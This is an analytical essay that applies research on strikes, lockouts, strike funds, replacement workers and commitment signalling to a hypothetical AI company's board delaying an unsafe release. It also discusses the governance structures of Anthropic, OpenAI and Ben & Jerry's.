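Strikes are only the most visible way for workers to put pressure on an employer. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) examined 5,002 negotiations involving large groups of American workers between 1970 and 1989. In 47 per cent, the old contract expired and the workers carried on under its terms while talks continued. Only 10 per cent led to a strike. Workers who stay can still press the employer by doing exactly what the contract requires and no more, and customers may hesitate to place orders while a strike is possible.

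Cramton and Tracy argue that workers strike when the old terms have become bad enough. Inflation that has reduced real wages since the last contract makes staying at work less attractive, and several American and Canadian studies found that it leads to more strikes. The existing terms are very poor for Larkfield's investors, because a company with no product on sale earns them nothing, so they would probably choose harsh pressure. If Larkfield had an older product that still sold well, they might keep funding the company and complain instead.

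Deadlines mattered in these negotiations, as they did in the laboratory. Excluding contracts renewed early, only 12 per cent of negotiations settled before the old contract expired. Of those still open, 15 per cent settled on the expiry date and 24 per cent on the following day, and the daily rate then dropped to between 2 and 4 per cent. After the first week, roughly 11 per cent of the remaining disputes settled each week for the first hundred days. A dispute that had lasted two months was thus about as likely to end in the next week as one that had lasted two weeks. A board that has refused an ultimatum should watch the day after the deadline closely, but after that it can't infer much from how long the dispute has lasted.

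### What predicts a concession in different periods

Having other job opportunities seems to have helped workers in every period. In the 1880s strikers won more often where unemployment was low. Later studies seldom record who won, but they do record how long strikes lasted. Harrison and Stewart, as summarised by Cramton and Tracy, found that Canadian strikes since 1946 were shorter when the economy was strong. Susan Vroman found that strikes in American manufacturing between 1957 and 1984 were more frequent but shorter when unemployment was low. Workers may have been readier to strike when they could find temporary jobs, and employers quicker to settle when they had plenty of orders. However, a study of British manufacturing in the 1980s found more strikes where jobs were scarce. If the North American pattern applies to investors, Larkfield's board should expect more threats during an investment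 boom, when the investors have many other companies to fund.

Union support also made strikes much more likely to succeed, though a simple comparison understates the effect. Bittarello compared 3,191 strikes involving unions with 2,172 that workers had started on their own. After standard statistical adjustments, strikes with union support were only about 12 percentage points more likely to succeed. But workers with union support could challenge tougher employers. To correct for this, Bittarello used the location of local branches of the Knights of Labor. The Knights paid recruiters to found branches, and recruiters preferred places that no branch had claimed, so Bittarello argues that a branch's location did not depend on whether local strikes were likely to succeed. By this estimate, union support raised the success rate by 32 percentage points, from 38 per cent. It also made strikers much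 less likely to lose their jobs.

The unions apparently helped strikers mainly by making employers more likely to give in. They did not make strikes longer or increase the gains of successful strikers. If employers expected organised workers to hold out, they had less reason to wait, which would explain how workers could become stronger without strikes becoming longer. A safety body with a reliable backer, such as a foundation that has promised to replace lost funding, might benefit in the same way even if the backer never had to spend the money. The body's record could still look mediocre if the backing encouraged it to take on harder disputes.

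The size of such effects doesn't transfer well, even between neighbouring states. Card and Olson's analysis covered strikes for a raise in Illinois, Massachusetts and New York. When Bittarello repeated it with strikes of all kinds from every state up to 1894, union involvement still helped the workers, but the estimated effect was less than half as large. Larkfield's directors could reasonably conclude that they are in more trouble if all the investors stop paying than if half of them do, but they could not apply the 9 points from the table above to a boardroom.

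The subject of a dispute also affects which theory fits it. *What Did Unions Do* (Huberman and Young, 1995) compared several models using Canadian strikes from 1901 to 1914. The screening model did poorly for strikes about matters other than wages. A model of strike waves with elements of the war of attrition best fit strikes over several issues at once. A quarrel over whether to release a faulty product probably resembles these strikes more than a quarrel over pay. If the board and the investors agree that the fault needs fixing and disagree only about how long Larkfield can wait, the models of wage bargaining become more useful, and a partial concession becomes much more likely.

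## Lockouts, replacement workers and reserves

A lockout lets the employer, rather than the workers, choose when a stoppage begins. This choice matters most in seasonal businesses. LeRoy, in *Lockouts Involving Replacement Workers* (1996), gives the example of the American Ship Building Company, which had suffered five strikes in earlier busy seasons. When the company suspected its union of stalling so that it could strike in the next busy season, it locked the workers out during a slow period, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in 1965. An employer that chooses the timing can also prepare by filling warehouses and teaching managers to run the machines.

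A board that halts a release has some of the same advantage. Larkfield's directors could schedule the decisive tests just after the investors' payments have built up the company's reserves and before customers have placed orders. But the investors choose when to stop paying, and a board that finds a dangerous fault in a product already on sale can't delay its response until the timing is better.

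### What the records of lockouts show

Nobody has compiled a record of who won lockouts comparable to the one for the strikes of the 1880s. Lockouts are also hard to count, because since 1982 the US government has collected data only on stoppages involving more than 1,000 workers. Only about one in fifteen stoppages between 1947 and 1981 were that large. The Century Foundation, a think tank, therefore compiled its own list from newspapers, mediation records and information requests. It counted 32 lockouts among 833 stoppages in 1990, and 13 among 85 in 2015. Between 2010 and 2014, lockouts lasted an average of 147 days, compared with 35 for strikes.

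LeRoy studied lockouts in which the employer kept operating, usually with temporary replacements. The study covers 42 cases that reached the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that rules on such disputes. LeRoy gives lengths for 38 of them, which began between 1970 and 1991. Fifteen lasted less than about four months, six lasted between four months and a year, and 17 lasted more than a year. In 1986 the agency ruled that an employer could use temporary replacements even in a lockout started purely to win concessions. Before 1986, 8 of 26 lockouts lasted more than a year, and afterwards 9 of 12 did.

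An employer that can keep its plant running has little reason to settle quickly, which may explain the change. But the sample leaves out lockouts that the parties settled before a ruling. If a lockout was still going on when the agency ruled, LeRoy counted the ruling date as its end, so some of the lengths measure how long the agency took to rule. The sample is also small, given that a private research firm estimated there were 160 lockouts of all kinds between 1983 and 1988 alone.

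Canadian figures are more complete but no more conclusive. *Collective Bargaining, Strikes and Lockouts Under the Labour Relations Act, 1995* (Bartkiw, 2015) found that lockouts in Ontario were much rarer than strikes throughout 1980–2014. Lockouts may have become longer since 2000, but there are so few that their average length varies widely from year to year.

Employers tend to lock workers out when demand is slack and they expect to hold out longer, so the long averages don't show that starting a stoppage makes a side more patient. An employer in a weak position can let everyone keep working under the old contract, and an employer whose threat of a lockout succeeds doesn't have to carry it out. Safety bodies' refusals would look durable for the same reason if boards halted releases only when they had plenty of money.

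Even an employer that chooses when to start a lockout can misjudge how well replacements will do the work. In 2012 the National Football League locked out its referees in a dispute about pensions and pay, and brought in replacements, mostly from lower levels of football. The replacements made many mistakes, and on 24 September a disputed call on the final play decided a nationally televised game. Two days later the league agreed to raise the referees' pay and to keep their existing pension for five seasons, although it had wanted to end the pension at once.

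### Reserves that run out

In the earlier models, every day of a dispute costs the same. In practice, costs change when a warehouse empties, a strike fund runs out or replacements finish their training. Cramton and Tracy therefore divide a dispute into two phases with different costs. In their model, the wage the two sides would settle on today is a weighted average of the wages they would agree on if one phase or the other lasted for the whole contract. Each phase's weight is its share of the remaining contract.

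Cramton and Tracy consider a firm with 30 days of stock that is bargaining over a three-year contract. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the period after the stock runs out gets 97 per cent of the weight in the settlement. Suppose the workers would settle for $42 a day if the firm could sell from stock forever, and for $50 if it had no stock. They would then settle for 0.03 × 42 + 0.97 × 50, or $49.76. The month of stock saves the firm 24 cents a day per worker, even if the dispute ends in the first week, because both sides can see when the stock will run out.

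Having stock makes the dispute longer. A firm loses little money by waiting while it has stock to sell, so it has to wait longer to convince the union that it can't pay. If replacement workers will be ready after a few weeks, the firm's losses start high and then fall, and the model predicts a shorter dispute.

Reserves would help Larkfield more, because its dispute is over 26 weeks rather than three years. If it had $50 million and spent $5 million a week, it could last ten weeks, or 38 per cent of the delay the board wants. With $130 million it could last all 26. The engineers would then finish the repair before the money ran out, and the investors could no longer force an early release by stopping payments. They would have to try something else, such as replacing the directors.

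Strike funds help workers hold out, much as stockpiled goods help a firm. Cramton and Tracy cite an American study that found that unions with more liquid assets per member went on strike significantly more often. Public money can have a similar effect. When Cramton and Tracy were writing, New York and Rhode Island paid unemployment benefits to strikers after seven or eight weeks. In the two-phase model, such benefits should raise wages even in strikes that end before the payments start, because the employer knows they are coming. Researchers found that strikes were more frequent in those two states, though they couldn't measure the difference precisely.

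Airlines can't stockpile flights, so in 1958 six large American carriers agreed to insure one another. Under their Mutual Aid Pact, members paid part of their extra revenue to any member on strike. From 1962 the pact guaranteed a struck airline at least 25 per cent of its normal operating expenses, and from 1969 between 35 and 50 per cent, depending on the strike's length. It had moved more than $611 million between airlines when deregulation ended it in 1978. AI developers could in principle insure one another against the cost of delaying an unsafe release, though competition authorities might object to companies paying a rival to keep its product off the market.

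### Replacements and their hidden costs

The option to hire replacement workers can lower wages even if the firm never uses it. Suppose strikers could win $50 a day if the firm had no replacements, but replacements would let it hold the wage down to $40. Finding and training them would cost the equivalent of another $4 a day per worker over the contract. In Cramton and Tracy's model, a union that knows these figures asks for $44, and the firm accepts. The firm hires replacements only when the union is unsure of the cost. If the union guessed $9 and asked for $49, a firm whose real cost was $4 would start hiring.

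For Larkfield's board, the equivalent is a second group of investors willing to fund the company on worse terms. The directors might win a longer delay from their current investors by showing them a firm offer from this second group, even if the directors never accept it. Staff can also gain from an outside offer, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when Microsoft promised them jobs. A company with plants elsewhere can sometimes do without replacement workers. Bartkiw cites research on employers that shifted work out of the area during disputes, including a 2009 strike against the mining company Vale in Sudbury, Ontario.

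Some Canadian provinces have banned employers from using replacement workers. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) examined the effects of these bans in private-sector negotiations covering at least 500 workers between January 1967 and March 1993. Under a ban, the share of negotiations that led to a strike was 12 percentage points higher, compared with an overall rate of 16 per cent, although supporters had argued that the bans would reduce strikes. Strikes of all sizes lasted about 24 days longer, and real wages were about 4 per cent higher. The estimated average cost to an employer was 4.75 million Canadian dollars per contract.

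The increase in strikes just missed the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. Nearly all the evidence comes from Quebec, where the ban took effect in February 1978, because the bans in British Columbia and Ontario began only three months before the data end. Strikes had already become more frequent in the five years before the bans, so legislators may have been reacting to a temporary wave. Cramton and colleagues checked this by following Quebec over time, and found that the effect on strikes did not fade, as would be expected if the wave had passed. But John Budd, who studied manufacturing contracts from 1965 to 1985, found no effect on strikes or wages, and another study estimated that strikes lasted 7 days longer under a ban, rather than 24. Bartkiw advises great caution about using any of this research to make policy.

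American evidence agrees with the Quebec estimates. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, by Cramton and Tracy, found that unions used strikes less when replacement was more likely. By their estimate, a ban on replacement workers would have raised the share of negotiations that led to a strike between 1982 and 1989 by 3 percentage points, or nearly a third. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people press harder when the other side can't replace them, but how much harder is uncertain.

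Replacing people can also cause losses that nobody counts during the dispute. In 1994 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone demanded 12-hour rotating shifts and a 30 per cent pay cut for new workers. When 4,200 workers went on strike that July, the company began hiring replacements almost immediately. By May 1995 its plant in Decatur, Illinois, had 1,048 replacement workers. The union's strike fund was empty, and it offered to return without conditions. The company had won by the usual measures, and it imposed the terms it had offered before the strike.

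Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared tyres made at Decatur during the dispute with those made in other years and at other plants. The dispute-era tyres failed more often, even in the company's laboratory tests, which held speed, load and air pressure constant. After four years on the road, they were about 15 times as likely as tyres from other plants to have led to a financial claim, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*. Krueger and Mas estimated that the excess defects killed more than 40 people. In the four months after the company announced a recall in August 2000, its market value fell from $16.7 billion to $7.5 billion. The company closed the Decatur plant in 2001.

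Inexperienced replacements were only part of the explanation. Defects were unusually common in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and the regular workers were still making the tyres. They peaked in early 1996, when returning strikers were working beside the people who had taken their jobs. Resentment may therefore have mattered at least as much as poor training. Krueger and Mas warn against generalising from one firm, which they could study only because its tyres had failed so badly. Still, if Larkfield's investors forced out the engineers and hired new ones, the product could end up with faults that the original tests had never found. A board that had won a bitter dispute with its engineers would also have reason to inspect their work more closely.

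### Two governments that prepared

On 3 August 1981 most of America's air traffic controllers went on strike, although federal law forbade it. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then fired the more than 11,000 who stayed out. The Federal Aviation Administration had already planned for a strike, and it used supervisors, non-striking controllers and military controllers to run a reduced schedule. Airlines lost flights, but the system kept working. The union collapsed before the end of the year. The government took much longer to rebuild a skilled workforce, and it could wait partly because the airlines and their passengers bore much of the cost.

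LeRoy reports a common view that private companies copied Reagan's approach to the dispute, and strikes became much rarer afterwards. Cramton and Tracy suggest that the threat of replacement could also explain why uncertainty about a firm's profits stopped predicting disputes after 1981.

In February 1981 Margaret Thatcher's British government dropped a plan to close coal mines when the miners threatened to strike, because it had too little coal in reserve. It spent the next three years building up stocks at power stations and arranging for them to burn more oil. When the miners struck over closures in March 1984, winter was ending and demand for coal was about to fall. Most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, partly because the union had not held a national ballot. The strikers went back to work a year later without an agreement.

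In Kreps and Wilson's model of reputation, the government's retreat in 1981 would have given it a reputation for giving way. The government overcame this by making a strike easier to withstand, and the miners may have been slow to notice how much easier it had become. The miners were also divided in the later dispute, so coal stocks were not the only difference between the two. But the comparison suggests that a safety body forced to concede for lack of money can still win later if it uses the time to build reserves.

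### The baseball lockout of December 2026

Major League Baseball's agreement with its players expired at 11:59 p.m. on 1 December 2026. The owners locked the players out two minutes later, as the league announced in *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026). They want to limit what each team can spend on players. Their proposal would eventually set a ceiling of $258.2 million and a floor of $180.2 million, according to Radcliffe's *MLB locking out players over salary cap* (2026). The commissioner, Rob Manfred, has said of the cap and floor that "on that we will not compromise", and the union calls a cap a "nonstarter".

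In a letter to fans quoted in *MLB officially locks out players; labor fight risks 2027 season* (Brandt and Blum, 2026), Manfred said that the owners wanted to settle in the off-season and avoid a repeat of 1994. That year, play continued without an agreement until the players struck in August, and the season ended without a World Series. Radcliffe cites estimates that the strike cost the owners $580 million and the players $230 million. By locking the players out in December, the owners have taken away their chance to strike when a stoppage would be most expensive.

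They have also limited both sides' losses in the first phase, since there are no games to miss and players earn their salaries during the season. The two-phase model predicts a slow start in such a case, and Brandt and Blum report that nobody expects much progress before spring training in mid-February. Opening day is 24 March, 112 days after the lockout began. The 2011 and 2012 lockouts in American football, basketball and ice hockey all lasted longer, between 119 and 161 days.

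The players have prepared too. Their union will pay $225,000 to each player who joins its stipend programme, and it has told them the money will last through the 2028 season, as Passan reported in *MLBPA to start stipend payments amid lockout* (2026). But a fund helps a group hold out only while its members agree on what they are holding out for, and some people in management expect the players to split. On the 99th day of a lockout in 2022, all eight members of the union's executive subcommittee voted against the owners' offer, but the teams' player representatives voted 26–4 to accept it, which ended the dispute.

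### From wages to safety limits

The baseball owners and players could easily compromise on the level of a salary cap, but not on whether to have one. Many safety disputes are also over yes-or-no questions. In the wage models, an extra month of stock or a cheaper source of replacements moves the settlement by a few cents or dollars. But if Larkfield's engineers need the full six months, there may be no useful settlement between release now and release after the repair. Better reserves would then change the board's chance of getting the whole delay. The evidence on wages can show which side a change favours, but it can't predict the size of a compromise when no compromise is possible.

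Another difference is who owns the reserves. A union spends its members' contributions on a fight they usually support, whereas Larkfield's board would be spending the company's money to resist its majority owners. Those owners could try to remove the directors long before the $50 million ran out, so the money might be worth very little to the board. Labour law often protects locked-out workers from permanent replacement, but it doesn't protect directors. Regulators and safety teams also depend on budgets that others set. In estimating how long it could last, such a body should count only money that the other side can't take away, such as an endowment or a grant that a foundation has already paid.

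A safety body has one advantage over a union, though, because holding out can achieve part of its goal even if it later gives in. Workers who give up after three months on strike may get no raise at all. At Larkfield, three months of holding out would give the engineers time to complete half of the repair. The investors would then be fighting to bring the release forward by three months instead of six, and they would have less to gain with each week that passed. This works only if the engineers stay, so the reserves should cover their salaries first.

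## Rules and public promises that make it hard to back down

Reserves let a board hold out longer, but outsiders can't be sure that it will use them. If Larkfield's directors announce that they will never release the product unrepaired, the investors have little reason to believe them unless breaking the promise would hurt the directors or they have already given something up to show they mean it.

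### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon compared tying hands with sinking costs in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a threat in front of voters who will remember it. They sink costs when they spend something now that they can't get back, such as the money it takes to mobilise an army.

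For Larkfield's board, let winning be worth 100, conceding 40 and collapse 0, as in the earlier example. The directors would concede if they were sure the investors would carry out their threat. Now suppose the directors publicly promise to hold out, and breaking the promise would reduce their payoff by 50 because engineers and customers would leave. Alternatively, suppose they make no promise and instead spend 65 on outside tests, which they must pay for whatever happens.

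| | Investors give way | Board concedes | Company collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Public promise | 100 | −10 | 0 |
| 65 spent in advance | 35 | −25 | −65 |

Once it has made the promise, the board would rather see the company collapse than concede. Spending alone doesn't change what the board would do, because conceding is still better than collapse by 40. It can only show the investors what sort of directors they face. Winning is worth 100, so directors who spend 65 to win end up with 35. Directors who value conceding at 40 wouldn't do that, but directors so worried about injuries that they value conceding at −20 would. If the sum were below 60, both sorts of directors would spend it, and the investors couldn't tell them apart.

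The board loses nothing by promising if the promise works, whereas money it spends is gone even if the investors yield the same day. But if the investors turn out to be unwilling to yield, a board that has promised can't save the company by conceding. Fearon's model has the same trade-off. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they run a greater risk of war.

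An earlier paper by Fearon, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), treats a crisis as a war of attrition in which the penalty for retreating grows over time. This penalty, called an audience cost, is the support a leader loses by taking a public stand and then abandoning it. The side whose audience costs grow faster is less likely to retreat, and if the crisis lasts long enough, both sides prefer to fight. Fearon thought this gave democracies an advantage, since voters can remove a leader who backs down. Larkfield's directors have the opposite problem, because the investors, who are best able to remove them, want them to back down. The directors' promise is credible only if other people, such as the engineers, can also penalize them for breaking it.

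### Whether audiences punish a retreat

Michael Tomz tested audience costs in a survey reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict. In another, the president threatened to push out the invaders and then did nothing. About a third of respondents disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was wider when the president had gone further before retreating.

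Later experiments generally found a penalty too, along with ways to reduce it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that people were much more forgiving if the president cited new information to explain the retreat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that the usual experiment combines the reactions of people who dislike the broken promise with those of people who dislike that the president threatened force at all. A board might therefore lose some supporters when it takes a public position, and lose more if it then backs down.

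Reading about an imaginary president is very different from living through a crisis. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found that audience costs seldom mattered much. Leaders preferred vague threats that left them room to retreat, and the public cared more about whether the policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. Historians might rarely see leaders penalized because leaders who fear the penalty avoid clear promises, but that would also mean clear promises do little to make threats believable. Companies presumably like room to retreat too, so the exceptions in a safety policy deserve as much attention as its main promise.

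### When both sides commit

Larkfield's investors can make promises too. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) examines two bargainers who may each commit to a demand before they know how much backing down would harm them. Each then privately learns this and decides whether to stand firm. If both find that backing down would harm them too much, they deadlock, even though both behaved sensibly.

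A simplified version shows why. Suppose each side's attempt to commit has a 30 per cent chance of holding. If only one commitment holds, that side wins. If neither holds, they compromise, and if both hold, they deadlock. For each side, winning is worth 100, compromise 70, conceding 40 and deadlock 0. If the investors attempt to commit, the board averages 63.7 by attempting it too and 61 by not doing so. If the investors don't, the board averages 79 by attempting it and gets 70 by not doing so. The board should therefore attempt it either way, and so should the investors. Both then average 63.7, although each would have got 70 if neither had tried to commit, and 9 per cent of their disputes end in deadlock.

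The result changes if the directors fear that a careless rival would take over after a collapse. With deadlock worth −100 to them, matching the investors' attempt would give them only 54.7, so they should let the investors commit alone. More reliable commitments also change the result. If each commitment had a 60 per cent chance of holding, an ordinary board that matched the investors' attempt would get about 45, compared with 52 if it didn't. Each side would then want to commit first and make sure the other knew. A safety policy that a company publishes years before any dispute has this advantage if the company can't easily change it.

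### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's old commitment to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready was a promise of this sort. It dated from the company's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023. But Anthropic's own board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who now choose most of the company's directors.

Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company would no longer hold back a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor released a comparable or better one. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026)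 reports that the company's filing for its stock-market listing in October took the same position. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but it won't slow the development of the most advanced AI unless others do too.

Mowshowitz complained that the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Two years before the change, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, made a broader criticism. In an article quoted by TIME in May 2024, they wrote that without outside oversight, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially when immense profits are at stake.

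Anthropic's explanation resembles the excuse that worked in the survey experiments, that circumstances had changed. But the problem of competition was already known. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) had warned in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that caution at one developer does little good if its rivals press ahead. The promise was most likely to be burdensome when rivals did so, which is the situation Anthropic later gave as its reason for dropping it.

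Investors didn't impose an audience cost for the change. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, after fees, from its share sale in November 2026. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83. Others may still have minded. Investors are the people least likely to punish a safety concession, and any loss of trust among staff or regulators would be harder to see.

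The *Journal* report appeared on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum. Anthropic thus dropped its pause commitment in the same week that it kept another commitment by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Accepting those terms would have been an obvious surrender to a named opponent in front of its own engineers. A promise is probably easiest to abandon before anyone has tested it, and the pause commitment had never forced the company to stop, so nobody could point to a dangerous model released because Anthropic dropped it.

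Changing a policy is also less embarrassing than breaking it, because a company that changes its rules before releasing a model that would have violated them can say that it has reconsidered. California's law on advanced AI allows such changes, but it makes quiet ones harder by requiring the developer to publish the new framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Larkfield's directors could bind themselves more firmly by promising customers a large payment if the product goes on sale before an independent engineer has approved it, because they couldn't cancel that promise by a vote.

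### Replacing the people instead of outlasting them

Even a firm promise may not bind the directors' successors. In the war of attrition, Larkfield's investors stood to win $40 million and lost $4 million a day. If they could call a meeting and replace the directors within a week, they would win for certain at a cost of at most $28 million. The board's patience and reputation for stubbornness wouldn't matter. Waiting would cost the investors more than the $40 million only if replacing the directors took longer than ten days.

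OpenAI's structure makes it very difficult for investors to replace directors. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, although it owned only 26 per cent of the shares after the 2025 restructuring. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the business's directors in any 12 months, but only with two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation. Microsoft owned 27 per cent of the company and the remaining shareholders 47 per cent. If votes follow shares, no removal could pass without Microsoft, and the Foundation could then fill the empty seats with people who held the same views. Fried and Reiter reasonably conclude that this removal power is weak.

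The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so replacing the business's directors wouldn't remove the committee's power to halt a release. Under OpenAI's charter, directors can't be liable for putting the mission ahead of profit on safety questions. Investors who want to change a safety decision would therefore have to persuade the Foundation's directors or frighten them into resigning.

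Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less power than OpenAI's committee because it can't halt a release itself. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic. By spring 2026 they could appoint four of the seven directors, or 57 per cent. But the charter allows some decisions to require the votes of 61 per cent of the directors or the consent of one particular director whom investors elect. The agreement that lists those decisions is private, so outsiders can't tell how much power the majority gives the trustees.

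A large enough majority of stockholders can also rewrite the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The Trust's legal advisers described this power as "a kind of failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They said the required majority would grow over time because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and point out that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the size of the majority.

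The listing changed who can end the Trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders were to hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. If votes on the Trust count in the same way, outside investors can't end it without the founders. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, and that the trustees will gain real control only when enough founders have left. This arrangement helps the company resist a threat from its new shareholders, who can sell their shares but can't easily replace anyone. It doesn't help the trustees in a dispute with the founders, where they would be in much the same position as Larkfield's board.

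### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, use "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually worry that guardians will give way to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians who answer to nobody may also go too far, harming investors and defeating their own purpose. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

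When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-seat board. Nine directors chose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the other two, and it controlled the finances, the daily operations and the choice of chief executive. The arrangement lasted two decades without an open break. By its own account, the board stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

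In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that its ice cream would no longer be sold in the Israeli-occupied territories and that it wouldn't renew its Israeli licence. Its board had wanted the statement to leave out any promise to stay in Israel, but the chief executive appointed by Unilever added one. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's board sued and later settled, and Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and give $5 million to human rights groups. A second lawsuit followed in 2024.

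The dispute ended with the directors' removal. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed the bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

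The directors failed to end sales in Israel, and the licensee ended up with stronger rights than before. It is less clear how much they cost Unilever. Fried and Reiter mention a fall of almost $10 billion in its market value, but acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. They also link the dispute to the chief executive's departure, although the Reuters headline they cite mentions a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a related arbitration.

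The case is also a doubtful example of guardians with too much protection. These directors couldn't control the company's staff, money or website, and Unilever bypassed them. They kept their seats through four years of open conflict, then lost them within weeks when a new owner rewrote the rules. Their independence let them start a conflict they didn't have the power to win. A safety body that could criticise a release but not stop it would have a similar problem.

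### Drift towards profit

Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and reversed itself within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, draws a nearly opposite lesson from the same events. "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for companies' tendency to drop their social aims under market pressure. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people when they limited the power of ordinary shareholders but paid engineers and suppliers partly in shares. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also stop the company from working.

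The sums involved make this plausible. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter suggests paying staff more if the company meets safety goals, but notes that somebody has to measure safety and that a serious danger might appear only long after the usual three-year period for such awards.

Some later events fit the idea of drift. OpenAI abolished its limit on investors' profits in 2025, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. But staff who own shares don't always push for profit, and the need to keep its engineers' trust gave Anthropic one reason to refuse the Pentagon's terms. That refusal is a weak test because the contract was a small part of the company's revenue. A better test would be a pause that cost staff a large part of their wealth. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*,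 likewise urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

Recent events give less support to the argument that guardians do too much. Fried and Reiter count only three companies with this kind of conflict between guardians and investors, and they admit that OpenAI's current guardians probably won't repeat 2023 soon. They point out that rivals have caught up and that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter identifies much the same pressures as likely causes of drift. Both arguments therefore imply that guardians in the near future will be too cautious about using their powers.

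Insulation from investors doesn't seem to ruin companies by itself. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that foundation-owned businesses, which are common in Denmark, generally perform about as well as similar companies and often take somewhat less risk. Fried and Reiter object that foundations such as the one controlling the drug maker Novo Nordisk need profits to pay for their charitable work, so they seldom have to choose between profit and mission. The objection is fair because a safety body matters most when it has to make that choice.

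Fried and Reiter think a kill switch is a sensible compromise, because investors would hesitate to use it if humanity really were in danger. They would fear public criticism or government action, which is an audience cost of removing the directors. Whether they would face it depends on what outsiders know. If Larkfield's investors replaced the directors while the test results were secret, they could say that the old board had been unreasonable. That would be harder to argue if an independent engineer had already published the results.

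## Staff walkouts against boards: OpenAI and Market Basket

Staff can't usually vote directors out as shareholders can, but they can threaten to leave together. If most of Larkfield's 100 engineers resigned, the board would have nobody to repair the fault. In 2023 such a threat made OpenAI's board give way in five days. Staff at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, walked out in 2014 after some of its owners dismissed the chief executive. The walkout ended with those owners selling their shares. In 2025 a new board removed him again, and this time he did not return.

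### Why people leave together

An engineer who resigns alone gives up a good job and changes nothing. But once most colleagues are resigning, staying may be riskier than leaving, because the company might not survive. Economists call this a coordination problem, since each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

Suppose a job at Larkfield is worth 100 to an engineer if everyone stays, and 1 less for each colleague who leaves. An engineer who resigns loses some shares and has to look for work, so leaving is worth only 40 on average. Leaving is therefore better only if more than 60 colleagues leave. The engineers will all stay if they expect few resignations and all leave if they expect more than 60, even if they think equally badly of the board in both cases.

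Now suppose a rival publicly offers to hire any Larkfield engineer on nearly the same terms, which makes leaving worth 90. An engineer will then leave if more than 10 colleagues do. The offer removes most of the personal risk, and because everybody has seen it, each engineer knows that the others have less to fear too. The offer is even more tempting if the whole team can keep working together at the rival.

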